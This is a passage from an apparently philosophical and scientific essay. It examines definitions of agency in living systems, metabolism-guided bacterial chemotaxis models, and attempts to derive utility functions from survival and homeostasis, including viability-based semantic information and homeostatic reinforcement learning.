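S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between system and environment, but in the third the system changes p, a subset of those conditions, over some interval T. The diver's legs change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

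A ledge can also give way under someone, so the requirement is only that the environment doesn't typically make such changes. A more serious problem, which Barandiaran and colleagues partly acknowledge, is deciding what counts as a change in the conditions. A modeller can often treat a changing condition as one more part of the system's state, and the asymmetry then disappears from the equations. They reply that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't easily be treated this way.

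*Normativity* requires the system to regulate the interaction by a norm of its own, so an observer's approval of the result isn't enough. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm. An agent can fail to meet its norm, so the law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, which can't fail to obey it.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

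| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis helps the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

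The person and the kitten are agents in other respects. The full definition allows for this because it applies to one kind of interaction at a time. It requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also alter its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of those processes. A cell can therefore be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane.

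Nothing in this requires chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that the processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits.

### From lasting to having norms

The third condition depends on the claim that a system can have norms without anyone giving it any. Barandiaran and colleagues derive this from precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if its own activity stopped. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

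1. A cell is precarious.
2. It therefore continues to exist only if its processes run in certain ways.
3. The cell's own organization determines which ways those are.
4. Whether its processes run in those ways matters to the cell, because otherwise it will cease to exist.
5. So there is something that the cell ought to do, for its own sake, whatever it is actually doing.

The first three steps are factual. A chemist could find out, without asking what anyone wants, that the loop in the three-reaction cell must turn at least ten times a minute if the cell is to last. The problem arises at step 4. It is equally true that the loop must turn more slowly than that if the cell is to fall apart. Both facts follow from the same organization, so treating only the first as a demand requires a further reason.

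Defenders can answer that the two outcomes aren't equivalent, because things can be good for the cell only in the outcome where it survives. Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, held that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". But their answer shows only that the cell must exist for anything to be good for it. That doesn't make its existence good, since a person also has to exist in order to suffer.

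The gap is easier to see with the suggestion that habits can be autonomous. Each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next one, and the habit fades if the smoking stops. The habit is therefore precarious, and its own organization determines what keeps it going. By the same five steps, the habit ought to get its next cigarette for the habit's own sake, but few people would accept that the cigarette is good for the habit. One could restrict the argument to living things, but then the norms would depend on life, and precariousness alone would not be enough to produce them.

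A weaker conclusion still holds, namely that the cell's organization sets a standard of success that no observer chose. A biologist who calls a leaking membrane a malfunction can therefore be right or wrong about it. This satisfies the normativity condition if a norm is simply a standard of this kind. It doesn't provide a preference relation, because the standard only separates lasting from falling apart. It doesn't rank the many ways of staying alive unless we add a measure of how close the cell is to its limits.

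Barandiaran and colleagues also allow a system to follow its norm by correcting an imbalance that doesn't immediately threaten its existence, as long as the correction averts more direct threats later. A bacterium can therefore follow its norm by leaving a patch with little food long before it starves.

### A bacterium that steers by its metabolism

The regulation also has to come from the system as a whole. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system acts on the system like an external constraint. The swimming of *Escherichia coli* seems to fail this requirement on the usual account, in which sensors in the membrane control it directly, so that the bacterium will approach even saccharin, which it cannot use as food.

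That picture goes back to experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969. Adler found that some chemicals attract *E. coli* although it can't use them, that others it uses extensively don't attract it, and that some mutants can digest a chemical but no longer swim towards it. Later work complicated this. Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that glycerol, which the bacterium can use, attracted it at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had seen no attraction. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the use of a chemical eliminates attraction to that chemical only.

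Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how much a bacterium could do without sensors. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.) Their simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that breaks down over time but uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The more catalyst the bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble instead of run, so it tumbles on the spot when well fed and wanders off when hungry.

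Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square 200 units wide and tried six environments.

1. *One source of food.* The bacteria gathered around it.
2. *The same source, with another food everywhere at half its peak concentration.* The bacteria stayed more or less where they were, because they already had enough.
3. *Two foods in different corners.* They gathered in both corners. When the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the bacteria left that corner and stayed in the other.
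4. *Food everywhere, with a poison added later around one point.* They moved away from the poison.
5. *A food that requires a second substance, available only in a strip elsewhere.* The food attracted only those bacteria that had already wandered through the strip.
6. *Two resources increasing in different directions, plus a poison.* Over 50 runs, the bacteria gathered where the combination let their metabolism work well, which wasn't where either resource was most plentiful.

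The simulated bacterium can avoid a poison that none of its ancestors ever met, because it responds to the poison's effect on its metabolism. A bacterium with fixed sensors would ignore the poison unless it had evolved a suitable sensor, and it would keep swimming towards a food that it could no longer use. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A bacterium steering by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical by itself, while one with fixed sensors would need special machinery for the combination. *Behavioral metabolution*, by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, uses a related model to show that this immediate evaluation of new chemicals could also affect how bacteria evolve.

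In the second experiment, the bacteria were no longer attracted to one food when another was available, which would puzzle an observer who assigned each food a fixed value. A single internal quantity, the amount of catalyst, explains the change. Similarly, the overnight forager's choices look inconsistent only to someone who ignores its reserves.

The model is a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose its reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and swimming uses none of the bacterium's energy. They also report that the steering works even if the catalyst doesn't make more of itself. A simpler reaction that turned food into a product, with the product controlling the tumbling, would give much the same behaviour. So the bacterium's flexibility comes from the link between how it processes food and how it moves, and a machine that makes none of its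 own parts could have that link too. For example, a methane-powered robot that slowed down wherever its fuel cell delivered plenty of power would also leave areas where something had blocked the fuel cell.

Steering by metabolism also has drawbacks. In a later model, presented in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert 2013), the bacterium dies if it runs out of metabolic product or makes so much that it bursts. Egbert compared four rules for adjusting the food around the bacterium, after tuning each rule so that the bacterium survived from as many starting conditions as possible.

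- **Watch the food:** move towards a fixed concentration of food.
- **Watch the product:** seek more food when there is too little product inside, and less when there is too much.
- **Watch the change:** seek more food when the product is falling and less when it is rising.
- **Switch:** watch the change when there is little product, and watch the food when there is plenty.

Switching did best, while the rule based on the product level let the bacterium survive from the fewest starting conditions. A starving bacterium that follows the product rule keeps seeking food until its product reaches the target, and by then it may be surrounded by so much food that it can't escape in time to avoid bursting. The rule based on the food level worked better, but it fails a bacterium that needs extra food for a while to recover. The rule based on how fast the product changes did better than both, since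 that rate depends on the food outside and the product inside, but it left some bacteria close to death.

Egbert notes that the order of the first two rules might change in a different model. The reason for combining them applies more generally, since the right amount of food depends on the bacterium's condition as well as its surroundings. Sensors can also detect a trace of a chemical that is too faint to affect the metabolism but shows where more food is, an advantage this model leaves out. If real bacteria use both mechanisms, as experiments on *E. coli* suggest, a definition of agency that counted only steering by metabolism would leave out part of what helps them survive.

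### Agency as anticipation

Detecting food before it affects the metabolism is a simple form of anticipation, which is central to López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition of agency. They distinguish four properties that other writers often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it keeps producing the constraints that its own processes need. It is goal-directed if its activity favours conditions in which it can continue, so that it tends to compensate for disturbances. It is an agent only if it also selects among possible interactions with its surroundings based on what might happen. It is open-ended if it can also rebuild what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success for it.

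López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that definitions like the 2009 one by Barandiaran and colleagues are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to stable states. This isn't quite fair to the 2009 definition, which excludes thermostats by requiring a system to produce its own norms. The remaining disagreement is about cells that correct disturbances only after they happen. Such a cell can be an agent under the 2009 definition, while López-Díaz and Gershenson would call it goal-directed but not an agent.

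Their argument for anticipation starts from time. An enzyme does its work much faster than the cell can replace it. A drawing of which parts make which shows closure as a timeless circle, but in a real cell each part has to last until its replacement is ready. What the cell makes now depends on what it made earlier and limits what it can do later. López-Díaz and Gershenson give each process its own delay and write the whole as a network of probabilities. In one of the simplest closed versions, two processes φ and ψ depend on each other's past, so that the formula contains the terms

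p(φ at time t + τ | B at time t + τ, ψ at time t)

p(ψ at time t + τ | D at time t + τ, φ at time t),

where B and D are the materials they use and τ is the delay. By removing relations from the full network, they obtain simpler organizations, down to a single reaction in which nothing depends on the past. The result is only a partial order, since two organizations may each keep a relation that the other lacks, and López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against reading it as the history of life.

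These formulas show how the past affects the present, but that alone isn't anticipation. A rubber band's behavior also depends on how often it has been stretched. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that memory isn't enough. They say that an agent has to make and maintain the structure that prepares it for what may come, and that for the robust form of agency it must also be able to revise how it senses and responds. They don't mean that an agent needs a separate device for making predictions.

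The simulated bacterium without sensors leaves a poisoned area only after the poison has slowed its metabolism, while ordinary *E. coli* can swim towards sugar it hasn't yet absorbed. The simulated bacterium is therefore worse at anticipating, even though it better fits the requirement that the whole system do the regulating. *E. coli* doesn't clearly qualify either, because although it builds its own sensors, the saccharin example suggests that a single cell can't revise what they respond to when they mislead it. López-Díaz and Gershenson would need to say how much revision is enough, and over what time, before a biologist could use their definition to classify either bacterium.

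### Does the observer draw the line?

All these definitions assume that whether a system meets the conditions is a fact about the system. David Abel and colleagues deny this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They separate having a goal from adaptive behaviour, which splits the 2009 definition into four conditions, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on an arbitrary choice.

- **The boundary:** an observer can include a person's walking stick in the person or leave it out.
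- **The source of action:** a method such as Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents may find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **The goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptivity:** a fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

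Organizational closure at least partly settles where a system's boundaries lie. The walking stick doesn't depend on the person's body to continue existing, so it isn't part of the network that maintains the body. Closure also settles the case of bacteria that release enzymes to digest food in the water around them. The digestion depends on the bacteria's production of enzymes, enables their metabolism, and would run down without them. By the wording of the 2009 definition, it is therefore part of the system, even though it takes place outside the membrane.

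That answer doesn't depend on an observer's convenience, but the observer still has to choose which network a claim about agency concerns. If a neighbouring bacterium lives partly on the digested food and releases enzymes in return, the processes in both cells form a larger network that meets the same definition. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that agents can overlap and nest inside one another. Once the network is chosen, whether it maintains itself is a matter of fact. Closure also limits which goals an observer can attribute to a system. It excludes the broken thermostat's supposed goal, because the thermostat's existence doesn't depend on keeping the room at 20 degrees.

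In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection describes a consequence of Abel and colleagues' view without showing that the view is false. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still measure it objectively once they have chosen one. The worrying part is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, and the best reply would be a test that gives the same answer in every reasonable frame.

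Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information. In Class I, the output R is the input I multiplied by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, apart from noise. In Class II, the system applies a fixed transformation T, which can include memory. In Class III, the system's own output changes the transformation:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a thermostat switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages) and a memristor with added circuits that adjust its sensitivity. When they drove all three with a regular wave and plotted output against input, the thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, and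 the adjustable memristor's loop gradually shifted.

The test has the same problem it was meant to avoid. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is one that is either fully on or fully off. Their simulated thermostat also switches at regular intervals regardless of the input, so it doesn't respond to temperature as a real one does.

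The boundary between Class II and Class III is no firmer. The adjustable memristor changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations. If one counts the sensitivity as part of its internal state, the whole device applies a fixed transformation with memory and belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues use this reasoning to keep the ordinary memristor out of Class III. Whether the adjustable memristor passes the test for Class III depends on what one calls the state and what one calls the transformation. Abel and colleagues had this kind of choice in mind when they discussed adaptivity. The test also doesn't involve self-maintenance, so it can't help decide whether a system's goals are its own.

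### Is there anything to investigate?

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne dispute the claim that neither the mechanisms of physiology and development nor natural selection can explain how organisms pursue goals. Their subtitle calls agency "a concept without a research program". Their objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a definition of agency.

One response is that agency has been neglected for historical reasons. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* follows the historian Jessica Riskin in tracing this neglect to mechanistic thinking since the 17th century, when scholars attributed an organism's activity either to a divine engineer or to its parts. This history may explain why there was little research on agency in the past, but it doesn't show that the concept is useful.

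López-Díaz and Gershenson share some of DiFrisco and Gawne's impatience, complaining that biologists often use "agency" as a label for behaviour they don't yet understand. They offer what they call a falsifiable research programme, with provisional signs that an experimenter could use to recognize closure, anticipation and the other properties. In principle this answers the complaint, but the programme still needs results.

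The work on bacteria suggests experiments. Egbert proposes starving or overfeeding bacteria and then watching how they spread along a food gradient. If they steer by their metabolism, their feeding history should affect where they go, and different steering rules should produce different patterns of spread. Egbert and colleagues suggest that a possible real counterpart of the catalyst in their model is fumarate, a product of metabolism that acts directly on the motor that drives *E. coli*'s swimming.

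Still, a biologist could do these experiments without using the word "agent". The idea that metabolism affects how bacteria move dates back to at least 1953, long before Barandiaran and colleagues wrote their definition. Fumarate acting on a motor is also the kind of feedback mechanism that DiFrisco and Gawne prefer as an explanation.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) defend a more limited use of goals. An explanation in terms of a goal can be shorter and take less computation than one that follows every step, and it can suggest hypotheses about how something works. These are good reasons for a biologist to say that a bacterium is looking for food. But they support only as-if agency, since the explanation would be just as short for a robot that someone else had built and repaired.

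To show that self-maintenance itself matters, researchers would have to find behaviour that depends on it. They could compare two artificial cells with the same feedback between metabolism and movement. One cell would make its own catalyst, and the experimenters would supply the other's at the same rate. If the two behaved alike in every environment, the feedback would explain the behaviour and self-maintenance would add nothing. The simulated bacterium suggests that they would often behave alike. They seem most likely to differ when something damages the first cell's production of catalyst, because that would change only the first cell's behaviour.

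## Survival as a utility function

A cell's organization determines whether it lasts or falls apart, but decision theory requires a utility for every outcome. The most direct way to derive a utility function from physics is to measure how well a system keeps itself in existence and use that number as its utility. If this worked, theorists would not have to invent a goal for the cell, and any self-maintaining system that acted to make the number large would also be a decision-theoretic agent.

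### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such a number a viability function, and use it to put a value on information. They let a system and its environment run until some later time τ and calculate the system's viability at that time. Then they repeat the calculation after scrambling the match between system and environment at the start. The birds that hide food, for example, keep their memories, and the forests keep their hidden food, but which bird is in which forest is now random. The value of what the birds knew is the viability they lose:

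ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The loss is large for the birds over a year, but close to zero for rocks over a year and for hurricanes over an hour. An economist would value a stock market tip in much the same way, by comparing a trader's expected utility with and without it.

Some of the information a system has may not help it survive. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system has one bit of information about which, plus 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much of the information as possible without changing the system's viability, and call what remains semantic information. Here, that is one bit out of 1,001. They apply the same method to information a system acquires over time, such as a bacterium's measurements of sugar, by scrambling what it senses at each step.

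### Five locations and a hundred bits

In the worked example, an agent is in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and knows where the food is. At each step it moves towards where it believes the food is, and it eats the food if it is at most one location away. It starts with enough energy for five steps and dies if it hasn't eaten by then.

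The food is equally likely to be in any of the five locations, so the agent knows log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can reach it from where it stands, and confusing these three locations costs it nothing. It needs to know only whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere between them. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the information it needs is

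0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the value of this information by its effect on viability, which they define as negative entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state. They assume that being dead adds 100 bits, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. At τ = 5, scrambling the agent's knowledge lowers its viability by 22.1 bits.

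Most of this figure comes from the assumption that being dead adds 100 bits. An agent with a random belief starves if the food is at one end and it believes the food is in the middle or on the far side. That happens in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations of location and belief, or 24 per cent. A 24 per cent chance of adding 100 bits adds 24 bits on average, close to the 22.1 that the full model gives. If being dead added 1,000 bits, the agent's knowledge would be worth about ten times as much, although the agent would starve just as often.

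If the only outcomes were life and death, this would just change the unit of utility. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the value of information with the work needed to acquire it. Acquiring a bit of information and removing a bit of entropy each take at least kT ln 2 of work, so they divide 22.1 by 2.32 and conclude that the information is worth about 9.5 times the minimum work needed to acquire it. That ratio also depends on the assumed entropy of death. In reality the ratio could be enormous. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and a system has time to visit only one. Knowing where the hamburger is would be worth half a million joules on average, and acquiring that bit could take as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

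### A forager with a poor sense of direction

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a more lifelike forager and used the forager's expected lifetime as the viability function. The forager travels in straight lines across a field dotted with food, burning fuel at a constant rate. It can detect food from four units away and collect it from one unit away. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it has collected some.

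Sowinski and colleagues then made the sensor noisy, so that the forager set off in a direction chosen at random from a range centred on the correct one. They tried 200 noise levels, from a perfect sensor to completely random directions, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each.

Up to a certain threshold, noise hardly shortened the forager's life. The reason is geometrical. If r is the distance from which the forager can collect food and R the distance from which it can detect it, a forager that is off course by less than arcsin(r/R) still passes close enough to collect the food. Here that angle is about 14.5 degrees. If η is the fraction of a full circle covered by the possible directions, the threshold is

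η_c = (1/π) × arcsin(r/R) ≈ 0.08.

A sensor at the threshold supplies about 3.6 bits each time the forager detects food. A better sensor only shortens its route slightly. With a worse one, the forager sometimes misses the food, and its expected lifetime drops quickly. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel, and it was the same when Sowinski and colleagues made the forager wander at random until it detected something. But the sensor matters less overall where food is plentiful enough for the forager's speed. There, the forager collects more fuel by accident than it burns, and can live more or less indefinitely with a sensor that points in random directions.

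### Doing well and choosing

These models measure how well a system does, not what it prefers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried a version of their five-location agent that moves away from where it believes the food is. Its knowledge makes it more likely to starve, so that knowledge has a value of −13.7 bits. They regard this as a strength of the theory, because philosophers expect that meaningful information can mislead the system that has it.

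An economist who watched this agent would infer that it prefers to be far from food, and could find its choices consistent. But whenever the food is at one end, the agent makes a fatal choice, so viability can't be the utility function that its choices reveal. Viability would match the revealed utility function only if something, such as learning or natural selection, had made the agent choose what keeps it alive.

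The same example is a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's suggestion that the more semantic information a system has, the more of an autonomous agent it is. They leave open which measure to use. The agent that avoids food needs the same 1.37 bits for its behavior as the one that finds food, so the two are equally agents if the measure is the amount of semantic information. The agent that avoids food ranks below a rock, however, if the measure is the value of that information.

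### Reward as relief from a deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a creature that does learn to choose what its body needs. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. The theory usually takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, and the drive D measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

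reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the only need is energy, the set point is 10, and the drive is the square of the deficit. At level 6 the drive is 16. Two units of food bring the level to 8 and the drive to 4, so they are worth 12. At level 8 the same food reduces the drive from 4 to 0 and is worth 4. At level 10 it overshoots the set point and is worth −4.

With several needs, Keramati and Gutkin use the formula

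D = (Σ |set pointᵢ − levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need gives the squared deficit again. Now suppose the animal is 4 units short of water as well as 4 units short of food. The drive is √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and two units of food reduce it to √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.5. The food that was worth 12 is now worth only about 6. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that one need can suppress the appetite for something else, as when a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

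The theory also explains why an animal might disturb its own body before there is anything to correct. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated animal based on the theory learns the same response, because warming up in advance keeps it closer to its set point once the alcohol takes effect.

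Real animals apparently respond to an estimate of what food and water will do for them. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although both reduced their water deficit. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals make this estimate from taste, and that they like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate its benefit. So even if an animal's utilities come from its needs, the utilities inferred from its choices may reflect a mistaken estimate of what meets those needs.

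### What Keramati and Gutkin prove

Their central result is that maximizing reward and minimizing deviation from the set point lead to the same behaviour, provided that later rewards and deviations count for less by a factor γ per step. For any path that ends at the set point,

total reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × total drive along the way,

with both totals discounted. The initial drive is fixed, so the path with the lowest total drive has the highest total reward. The table shows three ways of getting from level 6 to level 10, with squared deficits and γ = 0.9.

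| Path | Total drive | Total reward | Total reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 15.6 | 16 |
| 6, 6, 8, 10 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 16 |
| 6, 2, 10 | 64 | 9.6 | 16 |

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the path starts and ends, so an animal would gain as much by nearly starving first as by eating straight away. Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount the future, but their model needs discounting because it rewards *changes* in the drive. If an animal were penalized at each step for its current drive, the direct path would be best even without discounting.

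A more serious limitation is that the proof compares only paths that end at the set point, which leaves out every path on which the animal dies. Suppose we include those paths and stop adding up drive and reward when the animal dies. An animal at level 6 that dies at once has a total drive of 0 and a total reward of 0. If it eats its way back to level 10 by the shortest path, it has a total drive of 4 and a total reward of 15.6. Dying would therefore minimize total drive, while eating would maximize total reward. To make the two criteria agree, we have to assign a drive to being dead, and the theory doesn't determine how large it should be.

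Keramati and Gutkin show that a learner can usually avoid dangerous states without knowing beforehand which states are dangerous. They started simulated animals 30 units from the set point and let them move up or down one unit at a time. The animals were punished for moving further away, so they drifted back before they had gone far. But the largest deviation among 100,000 animals was 61 units, so if the fatal limit had been 60, at least one would have died while learning.

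### The bird that won't gamble

A creature can also die by following its homeostatic reward perfectly. The overnight forager, for example, is a small bird that needs 5 units of stored energy at nightfall. If it has 3, the sure unit of food isn't enough, and only the gamble on 0 or 2 units can save it. But if its set point is 5 and its drive is the squared deficit, the sure unit reduces the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. The gamble has an even chance of leaving the drive at 4 or reducing it to 0, an average reward of 2, so the bird takes the sure unit and starves.

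Keramati and Gutkin count risk aversion as a success of their theory, on the grounds that rare but severe deviations could be fatal. Risk aversion makes sense for an animal near its set point, but not for one that will die unless it gets lucky. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions an argument that the drive function is compatible with how survival depends on the body's state in nature. The bird shows that this can't be true of every drive function in every situation.

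*Fatness and fitness* derives the set point from survival. In its model, an animal either rests in safety without food or forages at a small risk of being killed. The best strategy is to forage whenever reserves fall below a certain level, so the animal appears to defend a set point. Setting this level too low shortens the animal's life much more than setting it too high, because the risk of starvation increases faster than the risk of predation. A squared deficit doesn't capture this asymmetry, because it penalizes errors in both directions equally.

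It is less clear how real animals behave when they are short of energy. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an early study of yellow-eyed juncos, which avoided variable amounts of seed when they had plenty of energy and sought them out when they didn't. This pattern became known as the energy budget rule. A utility function based on survival predicts this pattern for the overnight forager, while one based on a squared deficit doesn't. A later version of the rule predicts that animals become indifferent to risk at very low and very high reserves, as the overnight forager does when its choice can't affect whether it survives.

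But *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that extensive tests have given the rule only weak support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards when the journey between patches was short. When the journey was long, which made the environment poorer, they spent equal time in both kinds of patch, so they stopped avoiding risk but didn't start seeking it. Their behaviour therefore doesn't clearly support either way of deriving utilities from the body's needs.

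### Who chooses the viability function?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system", so an observer still supplies the goal, though the appeal of viability was that they wouldn't have to. But they argue that it differs from an ordinary utility function in three ways: it is defined for any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy; staying in existence is necessary for achieving almost any goal over time; and it might be possible to derive the function from the system's dynamics.

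The second argument supports survival only as a means to other goals, so it gives a system with no other goals no reason to survive.

Later papers emphasize the third argument more. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", though they add that there are different ways to define a system's existence. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, describes the viability function as "not an externally imposed utility function", because it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. The function could, for instance, measure how well the system avoids a death-like attractor, a condition that it falls into and doesn't leave.

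A model's dynamics show which conditions are permanent. A forager with no fuel, for example, can't move to collect more, so it never recovers. But a boulder that rolls to the bottom of a valley also stays there, and nobody thinks it has died. The scientist still has to decide which permanent conditions count as the end of the system, and how to turn the answer into a number.

Bartlett and colleagues report that researchers have found thresholds like the forager's in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model planet whose organisms help regulate its conditions. These results show that the method applies widely, but they also make the choice of viability function more important, because it is much less obvious when a network of oscillators has stopped existing than when a forager has.

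### Frozen bodies and a rhinoceros

Negative entropy has the advantage that one can calculate it without knowing which states count as alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert justify it by proving that a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in its viability set, the states in which it can go on maintaining itself. If |X| is the number of possible states, |A| the number of viable ones and S the entropy, then approximately

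P(viable) ≤ (log₂|X| − S) / (log₂|X| − log₂|A|).

Suppose a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰ are viable. If its entropy is 55 bits, it has at most about an even chance of being viable. For real organisms, the viable fraction is far smaller. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living *E. coli*.

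But low entropy does not guarantee viability. If the entropy in the example falls to 10 bits, the formula allows a 100% probability that the system is viable, but the system could equally be in a low-entropy condition that is not viable. Freezing an animal solid, for example, lowers its entropy and kills it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem and add that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a person who somehow turned into a rhinoceros could keep a high viability without remaining the same thing.

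A system that maximized negative entropy would also violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose an animal could spend the winter in either of two burrows and would be equally safe and in perfect health in both. If a coin toss decides which burrow it uses, there is one more bit of uncertainty about the animal's state, so the toss has a lower viability than either burrow. But the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two burrows' utilities, so it can't be lower than both.

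The probability of being in the viability set doesn't have this problem, because it is the expected value of a utility that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Expected lifetime also fits the theory if the utility is the number of days lived. But someone has to specify the viability set, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call "incredibly challenging" even for *E. coli*, and expected lifetime can't be calculated without deciding when a life has ended. Distance from thermodynamic equilibrium would avoid both tasks, but the usual measure of it isn't defined for many open systems. For instance, the rolling currents in a liquid heated from below have no equilibrium to compare them with while the heating continues.

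### Ten days for certain

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as being alive, the ranking of options would depend on when one measures survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the amount of semantic information depends on when one calculates viability. In the five-location model, no agent can starve before the fifth step, so knowing where the food is hardly matters at τ = 4. There is only one piece of food, so the agents that find it also starve a few steps later, and from then on their knowledge makes no difference.

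The same dependence affects choices. Suppose a bird can stay in a valley with exactly ten days of food, or try to cross a mountain range. The crossing kills it after one day with probability 0.6, but otherwise it lives for 30 days.

| Viability measure | Stay | Cross | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive after 5 days | 1 | 0.4 | Stay |
| Chance of being alive after 20 days | 0 | 0.4 | Cross |
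| Chance of being alive after 40 days | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Expected lifetime in days | 10 | 12.6 | Cross |
| Median lifetime in days | 10 | 1 | Stay |

Sowinski and colleagues found that the forager's threshold was the same whether they used the expected lifetime or any percentile of the distribution of lifetimes. The threshold depends on whether the forager misses its food, which matters on all of these measures. The measures give different answers for the bird, because its choice depends on whether a few long lives make up for many short ones.

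If we discount the future, as Keramati and Gutkin do, what the bird should do still depends on which discount factor we choose. It should stay if each day of life counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, but cross if the factor is 0.99.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could choose the timescale more objectively by finding where information matters most to the system. This may be a good way to look for agents, but the timescale at which knowledge makes a large difference to survival needn't be the one that the bird's choices serve. If the bird reliably crosses the mountains, an observer can infer a longer horizon from its behaviour. The observer is then also fitting the horizon to the bird's choices, as with any other utility function.

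### Choosing between safe options

Survival also gives a safe animal little reason to prefer one option over another. If it will almost certainly live whether it eats nuts or seeds, the two options have almost the same utility. Exact ties may be rare, but in Ortega and Braun's model, an animal makes mistakes when differences in utility are small compared with the cost of information, so it would pick nuts and seeds about equally often. A strong preference between them would need some other explanation.

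Keramati and Gutkin can explain some of these preferences by the body's needs, since an animal may lack something that only one of the foods contains. They concede that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards that don't depend on a quantity the body regulates, such as novelty and companionship. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals, which then act as set points for money. Treating goals as set points would extend the mathematics to almost anything a person wants, but survival would no longer determine the set points.

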